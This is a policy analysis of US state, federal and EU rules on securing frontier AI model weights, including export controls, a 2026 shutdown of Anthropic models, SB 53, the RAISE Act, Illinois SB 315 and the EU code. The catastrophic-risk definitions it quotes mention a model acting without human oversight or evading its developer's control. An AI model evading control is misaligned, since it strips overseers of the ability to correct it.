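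A control on weights doesn't affect customers who use a model remotely, because they have no copy of the weights to be stolen or passed on. A control on access can stop such a customer from misusing the model, but it also blocks everyone else in the same country. It may be least effective against the users who cause the most concern. The NSA and its partners say Chinese companies already buy access through resellers that hide where requests come from. Those companies could have evaded a simple ban on foreign users, while an honest hospital in Canada would have obeyed it. Anthropic's shutdown did stop the resellers' customers, but only by cutting off all users.

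An export control on weights helps most with data centres abroad. If a developer keeps a copy of its weights in Singapore to give customers there faster answers, thieves have another place to steal them from. The government can refuse permission for the copy or make it conditional on guards, access logs and limits on outgoing data. The June directive would also have required a licence to send the copy, since it covered exports of the models themselves. But it would not have secured the copies Anthropic already had in the United States, which spies could still try to steal.

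### The argument that controls buy time

Export controls on weights can give defenders time, as good security does, by keeping copies out of badly protected data centres. In both cases, the benefit lasts only until an open-weight model catches up.

Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the directive with US attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Those controls failed because good encryption software became freely available around the world, and after that they mainly hurt American companies. According to the article, AI controls might last longer because the developer of a hosted model can cut off access, and because a frontier model needs data-centre hardware that few thieves own. But foreign states can afford the hardware, and open models keep improving.

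The June directive gave Anthropic 18 days, which it used to train the new classifier, and CAISI tested the result. If a single prompt really could have given anyone the full abilities of Mythos through Fable 5, that delay would have been worthwhile. A shutdown can also interrupt distillation.

On the public evidence, though, those 18 days achieved little. The technique that worried officials gave users only what they could get from other models, which stayed online throughout. Anthropic might also have built the classifier just as quickly with the models still running. The members of Congress asked whether officials had first given the company a chance to fix the problem voluntarily. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence before it had to comply, which suggests any such chance was brief.

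### The cost to defenders and allies

Any control on a model that finds software flaws also keeps it from people who want to fix them. Anthropic describes the disputed technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read code and repair its flaws, which security staff do every day. The shutdown also cut off partners who had Mythos 5 specifically for defensive work. Commerce seems to have recognised this problem, because the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure.

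Allies had to wait longer. Under the 2025 rule, the United Kingdom and Japan would have had much easier terms than most countries. The June directive made no such distinction, so a British hospital and a Russian spy agency both needed a licence. At a G7 summit lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned of damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that he expected it to hurt American AI companies and the economies that depend on them.

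Companies that fear another shutdown can download a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can then switch off. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Much of that share is probably due to low prices rather than fear of a shutdown. Still, each customer who switches makes the next American access control less effective, because fewer people depend on the models it covers.

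A control on weights affects these customers far less, since a hospital in Lyon can keep using a model whose weights never leave Virginia. But it restricts allies that want to run a frontier model on their own machines, perhaps because their data is too sensitive to send abroad. The government could ease this restriction by exempting allies that maintain good security, much as BIS planned to do in 2025.

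Officials could also replace private letters with a published rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, once it has worked out which technical features make a model dangerous. Every developer would then know in advance which models need a licence. But publishing those features might reveal much of the cyber threshold that the NSA keeps classified under the June order, so the administration would have to decide how much to disclose.

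## Laws and codes that require developers to secure weights

Export controls limit where a developer can send its weights, but they do little to regulate how it guards the copies it keeps. California, New York and Illinois address this with laws that make each large developer publish its own security practices and follow them, while U.S. federal officials still rely on a voluntary framework. The European Union's AI Act also covers weight security. A voluntary EU code sets out one way to comply and links the strength of a developer's security to how dangerous its models are.

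### What California makes developers publish

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold President Biden used in 2023. Operations from any later fine-tuning by the developer count toward the total. Only a "large frontier developer", one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, has to publish anything about weights.

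California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, including their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against tampering or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The legislature let each developer choose its own security practices. A company could satisfy the duty to publish by promising that two people will approve every access to the weights, or by promising only "appropriate access controls". But a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so one that promised two approvals would be liable if it let an engineer open the weights alone. Biden's 2023 order required only reports and did not make developers' promises binding. A California developer can weaken its promises later, but it must publish and justify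 any material change within 30 days.

The act doesn't define "unreleased", but the word more naturally means weights that nobody has published than weights of models that haven't launched. The act has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to customers. If "unreleased" meant "not yet launched", developers could also stop describing their security at launch, when the weights are still well worth stealing. Under the more natural reading, the requirement would cover the weights of a hosted model such as Claude, and a company that publishes its weights would have to describe its security only for the period before publication.

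### How cyberattacks enter the definition of catastrophic risk

Developers use these frameworks to manage "catastrophic risk". In SB 53 this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

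- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

For weapons, the definition requires only that the model help someone, but for cyberattacks the model must act more or less alone. If a gang uses a model to write an exploit and then breaks into 100 hospitals itself, the attack probably falls outside the definition, however many people die. The campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025 might not have qualified either, because a person chose each target, though that would depend largely on what a court considered "meaningful" oversight. The act's opening findings are broader and list AI-enabled hacking among the possible catastrophic risks, whether or not a person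 directs it.

The word "storage" in the definition matters most for weights. If a thief copies weights from a developer's badly protected server and has the model attack a power grid, the developer's storage arguably contributed to the disaster. The definition could therefore cover a cyberattack by a stolen model, but only if the model acts without supervision.

However, a large developer has to publish its weight security practices for any model above 10^26 operations, regardless of the model's cyber capability. The clause on weights would apply to the same companies even if the legislature had left cyberattacks out of the definition. Cyberattacks are one of several risks the frameworks address.

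SB 53 also contains a limited version of NTIA's marginal-risk test. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's dangerous answers by pointing to an open-weight model that gives the same ones, although NTIA would have taken the open model into account.

### Which thefts a developer has to report

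One clause of California's SB 53 makes the theft of model weights a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign spy agency could use a stolen frontier model for espionage for a year, and this clause would not require the developer to tell the state. If the stolen model disabled a hospital and a patient died, the developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

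A $2 billion cyberattack that injured nobody could still be reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk if the model acted without meaningful oversight. But the developer might never learn that its model was responsible if the attack came from a stolen copy running on someone else's machines.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that late amendments require developers to report certain kinds of incident only if they result in harm. This spares developers from reporting intrusions that cause no harm, but officials may not learn of a theft until someone has been hurt, too late to give defenders time to prepare.

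The act's whistleblower section is broader because it also covers thefts of weights that lead to property damage or loss. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, so a security engineer who found colleagues ignoring the company's published access rules could tell the state's attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

### What New York dropped and what it added

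New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. The version that lawmakers passed in 2025 would have required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that a compromise of model weights counted as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer might have had to report a theft before anyone used the stolen model.

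New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and it removed most of this. In the text printed by the New York State Senate (2026), the clause on weights, the definition of catastrophic risk, and the rule that a theft is reportable only if it results in death or injury all match California's word for word. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York's findings mention catastrophic risks in general but not hacking, which California's do mention, so cyber capability is, if anything, slightly less prominent in New York's law. Both states treat it as one risk among several, not as the trigger for requiring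 developers to secure weights.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds requirements that could affect security. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. This gives officials better grounds to reject a description that consists of one sentence about appropriate controls. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened.

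The third addition is a new office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, that can make rules to implement the act. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. Because that power concerns information, the office could probably ask for a fuller account of how a company guards its weights, but it is much less clear that it could order the company to guard them better. Large developers also have to register with the office, but the registration form in the act covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not security.

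### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. Its core requirements are substantially the same as those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks in the same limited way. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says has no equivalent in either state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's lawmakers considered audits but left them out of the final act.

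The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish their frameworks and hire auditors from 1 January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. This access is especially useful for weight security, because all three states let developers redact details to protect their own cybersecurity, so the public may see very little of this part of a framework.

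Spies might target an auditor who knows how a developer stores its weights. The act lets the developer make auditors work on its premises, restrict their notes and stop them from taking copies away. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

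| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-security practices due from | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2028 |
| Required description | How the developer "approaches" security | "In detail", how it "handles" security | How it "approaches" security |
| Minimum level of security | None | None | None |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |
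| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### How the EU code connects hacking ability to security

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk and to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risk here means risk that comes from capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws.

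Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains how to meet these duties. A template that the research organisation METR (2025) based on the code names four main risks: cyber offence, chemical to nuclear weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out what a company that signs the code has to do before it puts a model on the market:

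1. Identify the systemic risks that the model poses.
2. Analyse each one.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safety or security measures and start again.

Before that, the company has to write its own framework, which sorts risks into tiers and describes the safety and security measures each one requires. A company might put a model that can exploit only known flaws in its first cyber tier, and one that can take over a defended network in its third. It might then plan to stop criminal gangs from stealing the first-tier model and state agencies from stealing the third-tier one. If tests showed that a new model had reached the third tier, the company would have to tighten its security as the framework described.

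This ties cyber capability to weight security more closely than any of the three states does. A better score on hacking tests can lead directly to stronger protection for the weights, but cyber offence is still one reason among several, since a better score on biological tests can do the same. Companies also have some choice in how they respond, because the fourth step lets them add "safety and/or security" measures. A company worried about cyberattacks could therefore add filters and monitoring to its hosted model and leave its storage as it is, even though the filters would be useless against someone who steals the weights.

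Security measures depend on a "Security Goal", in which the company names the attackers it means to stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists measures against software exploits, unauthorised network access and insider threats, along with protection for unreleased model parameters. ASIS International adds that the chapter covers physical security. The company chooses its own goal, but the drafters expect its framework to be state of the art, so a goal far below its competitors' would be hard to defend.

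The framework must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. This could be the most useful requirement for protecting weights, because RAND's top-level measures would take years to put in place, and a company that waits until a model fails a test to consider them will be far too late.

### How a voluntary code relates to binding duties

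The code itself creates no binding obligations, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* points out. The obligations come from the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that don't sign the code must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The compliance company Dastra reports that in August 2025 the Commission concluded that the code adequately covers the relevant articles of the Act.

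The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office had to wait one year to enforce them for new models and two years for existing ones, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The office could therefore act from August 2026 against a company that launched a new model with poorly guarded weights, or from August 2027 if the model was already on the market in August 2025.

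The office may be limited in how much it can check. When the code came out, the chairs who had drafted the chapter wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and hire technical experts much faster. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, but they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. Unless the Commission changes the threshold, its staff could have to review the security of many models that few spies would want to steal.

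### Whether disclosure laws reward good writing

Critics object that a company can satisfy a disclosure law with a well-written document even if its security is poor. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to let agencies set standards, including minimum safety measures, and enforce them, which SB 53 doesn't do.

The state laws may discourage ambitious security promises. If a company publishes a rule that nobody may ever access the weights alone, it risks a penalty the first time the rule fails. A promise to "follow industry practice" carries very little risk, even for a company with worse security, so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend that wording.

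Defenders of these laws can reply that all three states prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or follow their frameworks. A company that falsely claims to log every access to its weights can be penalised, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. In Illinois, an auditor who asks for the logs would probably discover the problem. California and Illinois protect employees who report it, though MultiState notes that the final New York act has no whistleblower protections.

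The Illinois law's audit deals with companies that lie or break their promises, but not with those that promise too little. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the law but calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. An auditor can find out whether two people really approve each access to the weights, but doesn't assess whether that would stop a foreign intelligence agency. The centre accepts that the audits will work only if developers publish concrete frameworks.

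New York's requirement for detail could help with that. A developer that operates in all three states will probably write one framework for all of them, and an auditor in Illinois can then check whether the developer keeps the detailed promises it added for New York. Even so, neither state can penalise a company for describing weak security honestly and in full. The EU's AI Office is in a better position because the AI Act requires adequate protection, whatever a company has promised.

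The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the state laws cover, and it is trivial for the largest developers. Specialised hardware to stop a government from copying weights would cost far more. An Illinois audit report might be a stronger incentive, since a bank or defence contractor could learn from it that the company's staff had been copying weights without approval.

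## How concrete the demands are

An auditor can check whether a developer follows the rule "two people must approve every access to the weights". If the rule is "protect the weights appropriately", the auditor first has to decide what it means. Six questions bring out how much a document leaves open:

1. Who must act?
2. Which models does the demand cover?
3. Which attacker must the protection stop?
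4. What measures does it require?
5. Who checks?
6. What follows from failure?

The table applies them to each document's demands on the security of weights, or of models in general. "Silent" means the text gives no answer. The table omits the two export measures because they restrict who may receive or use a model and don't address how its developer guards it.

| Document | Who must act | Which models | Which attacker | What measures | Who checks | What follows from failure |
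|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers of potential dual-use foundation models | By default, those above 10^26 training operations | Sophisticated threats to training; silent on weights | A report on whatever protection exists | Commerce receives the reports | Silent |
| NSA and allied guidance (Apr 2024) | Nobody; advice to organisations that run AI systems | Any | Silent on how strong | Encryption, vaults, two-person access, logs | No official | Nothing |
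| RAND's SL3 (May 2024) | Nobody; research | Left to the reader | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that limits copying, two layers of defence, an insider-threat programme | Silent | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Sixteen companies, voluntarily | Those with unreleased weights | Insiders; outsiders unnamed | Strong security controls, undefined | No official | No penalty |
| National Security Memorandum 25 (Oct 2024) | Federal agencies | Those with "powerful AI capabilities" | Foreign states | Help and advice; none for developers | Agencies report on their own work | Silent |
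| AI Action Plan (Jul 2025) | Federal agencies, with leading developers | "AI innovations" | "Malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others" | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Each signatory of the code names its own | "Adequate" protection; the code gives examples | EU AI Office | Enforcement, since Aug 2026 for new models |
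| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Those above 10^26 operations | Insiders and outsiders, with no grade | Whatever the developer publishes | An outside auditor, in Illinois only | Up to $1 million; in New York and Illinois, up to $3 million for repeats |
| Executive Order 14409 (Jun 2026) | Agencies; developers may join | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Adversaries and insiders, with no grade | "Appropriate" terms during government access | Silent | Silent |
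| NSPM-11 (Jun 2026) | Four senior officials, with willing companies | "Most cutting-edge AI technologies" | Distillers; otherwise silent | Optional help, such as staff vetting | Silent | Silent |
| White House Accord (Sep 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | The signatories' models | Silent on theft | None for weights | An outside auditor, for other controls | No formal enforcement |

RAND's SL3 is the only entry that pairs a specific kind of attacker with measures to stop it. The NSA's guidance also lists measures that an auditor could check. Both are voluntary, and the laws that do bind developers don't specify how strong the protection must be. They leave that to the developer or, in the EU, require adequate protection, where what counts as adequate is open to argument.

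Most of the documents are weakest on verification. Brundage (2026) and his co-authors write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director determines which models count as covered. Ropes & Gray point out that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency and not a civilian regulator. But that decision is about whether a model is dangerous, and the order, as printed in the Federal Register, assigns nobody to inspect how the developer stores it.

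### One developer at three dates

Suppose a US developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Two American data centres each hold a full copy of the weights, which 400 employees can access. In testing, the model completes a long attack on a simulated company network. As far as UK AISI's tests show, no model could do this in 2024 or 2025, so for those years the example is a hypothetical test of the rules.

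In mid-2024, President Biden's order would have required the developer to tell the Commerce Department who owned and held the weights, how it protected them, and what its hacking tests had found. Officials would have learned about the attack and the 400 employees. The developer could then have left all 400 on the access list, because the order required only an accurate report. The developer could also have rejected the NSA's new advice on two-person access.

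By August 2025, the developer had no federal obligations concerning the security of its weights. President Trump had revoked the order. Officials weren't enforcing the export rule, so the developer could have sent a third copy of the weights to a data centre abroad without the licence that rule required. The Action Plan, published a month earlier, asked agencies to work with such companies but required nothing of the companies themselves. The developer could volunteer its model for testing by CAISI. California's law was still a few weeks from passing.

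The EU's AI Act was the only binding rule at the time that could apply to how the developer guarded weights in Virginia or Texas. If the developer launched the model in Europe that month, the Act required adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings that housed it. A regulator could reasonably have doubted that unrestricted access for 400 people was adequate, but the AI Office could not enforce this requirement for another year.

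In December 2026, California law requires a developer with 400 employees to publish and follow its practices for securing unreleased weights. If the developer writes that "only authorised staff" may access the weights, it can still authorise all 400, but if it sets a limit of 50, it risks a penalty when it gives one more person access. In Europe, the AI Office can now act against the developer for inadequate protection. If the developer has signed the EU code, it must also have specified which attackers it intends to stop, and it would find it hard to justify listing only amateurs if its model can take over a network.

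Under federal law, companies still decide whether to offer the government early access to a model that the NSA has determined is covered. According to Mondaq, officials would settle the safeguards for model weights only when they implemented the order. Pressure to take part could lead a company to let the NSA test its model, but the company could do so without removing anyone's access to the weights.

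Signing the White House Accord wouldn't shorten the list either. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), signatories agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but those controls concern whether models get into other systems in unexpected ways.

At all three dates, the developer decided how many employees needed access, whether both data centres needed a full copy, and whether to prepare for a criminal gang or a foreign state. Only European law put a real limit on those choices. The most specific demand on the developer may therefore come from its own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a component shared by the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026)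 describes the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as setting capability thresholds that trigger stronger security.

A company's own policy can tie the security of model weights to cyber capability, which most of the government texts don't do, by requiring more secure storage of the weights once a model passes a hacking test. The company can rewrite that policy, though California's law now requires large developers to justify such changes publicly.

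### Why the demands are so loose

Fear of slowing the industry is the most clearly documented concern. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks called Trump to object to the 90-day review before he cancelled the May 2026 signing of the cyber order. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* also records the industry's complaint that the longer period would delay products.

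This evidence is all about when officials get to see a model. Neither account describes a company objecting to stricter storage of its weights. Companies might well object, since strict access controls make researchers wait for approval, but they also have a commercial interest in preventing theft.

Not all companies want lighter rules. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says many views about AI safety are sincere, but large developers also worry about cheaper rivals. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. An expensive security rule could suit a large developer if its smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply. Companies may therefore ask officials for weak rules or strict ones, and either request can be self-interested.

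Limited legal authority explains some of the federal wording, such as NSPM-11's offer to help "willing" companies. The Congressional Research Service says federal AI policy relies largely on voluntary evaluations, partnerships and agencies' existing authority. It mentions a bill that would require testing of some models before deployment, but developers would still decide how to store the weights.

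Yet when officials were worried enough about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they turned to export law within days. The legality of that step is disputed, so it doesn't prove that the government could impose a security standard the same way, but it suggests that officials sometimes test the limits of their authority when they care enough about the outcome.

The explanation is much weaker for the states, because lawmakers in California and New York had the power to set a minimum standard but left it out.

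Secrecy may make some demands look vaguer than they are. The terms reported from the White House's unpublished framework, such as restricted access and detailed logs, are more specific than anything in the June order. According to Nolan, the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, so they presumably know its terms.

That doesn't help companies that weren't at the preview, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says that American allies outside the process have to guess how it will work, and Conner lists as an open question whether developers may share models with foreign governments. Even participants may have to wait, because the order sets no deadline for the government to respond to them, as the law firm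 Wilson Sonsini notes.

Secrecy also can't account for the Action Plan or the state laws, which are vague in public.

The lack of agreed standards better explains a failure to require the strongest protections than a failure to require ordinary ones. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* recommended that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agree on the most important activities for developers and write a detailed catalogue of controls. IAPS's more recent *After Mythos* proposed a small pilot in which agencies and companies would run models under advanced security to find out whether the measures are feasible and what they cost. Legislators have good reason not to require RAND's SL5 until the feasibility and cost are known.

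But agencies and researchers had already described many useful measures. By May 2024, a legislator could have copied two-person access from the NSA and insider-threat programmes from RAND. The lack of standards doesn't explain why the developer in the example can still give 400 people access in December 2026.

Officials can also defend loose wording as flexibility. Models have become so much better at hacking that a law listing the right security measures for 2024 could already be out of date, and a company might keep following it after attackers had found a way around those measures.

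This is a good reason to leave the security measures unspecified, but not to leave out who the attacker is, who inspects and what the penalty is. Suppose a law required developers of certain models to be able to stop a gang of ten skilled criminals with $1 million, but let them decide how. If better AI tools made such gangs more dangerous, developers would have to strengthen their protection even if nobody rewrote the law. An inspector could check compliance by hiring ten skilled testers with a similar budget to try to break in. The EU code comes close to this, except that each company chooses which attackers to defend against.

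### Two firmer proposals from November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Feldman and colleagues proposed eight measures for the president in an article in Just Security. They answer the first of the six questions differently from most documents in the table, because they want Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility. The proposal concerns leading companies, so whether it covers a developer would depend on the developer's place in the industry rather than one model's score on a hacking test.

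Treating the matter as one of national security also makes foreign states the natural attackers to plan for. The remaining answers depend heavily on which powers a president uses. If an agency writes security measures into a contract, it can inspect the supplier and end the contract if the supplier fails to meet them. A developer with no federal contracts could decline the same measures, unless a new or existing statute let the president require them.

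The main objection is that a president's measures may not last. Biden's reporting duty ended less than 15 months after he signed the order. RAND's top-level measures might take about five years to put in place, which is longer than a presidential term. A developer asked to spend billions on special buildings and hardware would want assurance that the next president would keep the requirement, which the current president couldn't give.

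*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have the government define levels of hazard and attach required safeguards to each. It is more complete than any document in the table:

- **Who must act:** NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale and publish it within six months. Developers would then have to meet it.
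- **Which models:** the levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test the levels against real incidents.
- **Which attacker:** the agencies would need to settle this when they wrote the safeguards for each level.
- **What measures:** each level would have its own set, and a riskier model would need stronger protection.
- **Who checks:** independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as federal examiners do at large banks and nuclear plants.
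- **What follows from failure:** companies that hid known risks would face "real consequences".

The network attack in the example would presumably put the developer's model at a high cyber level. If the safeguards for that level included limits on access to weights, an examiner could ask for the list of 400 names at each data centre and tell the company to shorten it, so the hacking result would directly change who could copy the weights. But the agencies might leave weight security out of the safeguards and respond to cyber risk with filters on the hosted model instead.

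The proposal is modelled on how the United States handles nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, and this comparison is the part most open to criticism. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difficulty is that a model's hazard is harder to measure than that of plutonium, which an inspector can weigh and which will be about as dangerous next year as it is today. A developer can make a model better at hacking without releasing a new one, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Examiners would have to retest a model after every significant update, and a company could find that its data centre no longer met the rules for a model it had been running for months.

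The hazard can also spread beyond the system's control. A laboratory can lock up a pathogen and remain the only place that has it, but once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, no American examiner could restrict access to its hacking skills. The agencies would need a rule for lowering a model's cyber level when the public can download a model that is just as good at hacking, while leaving its biological level unchanged.
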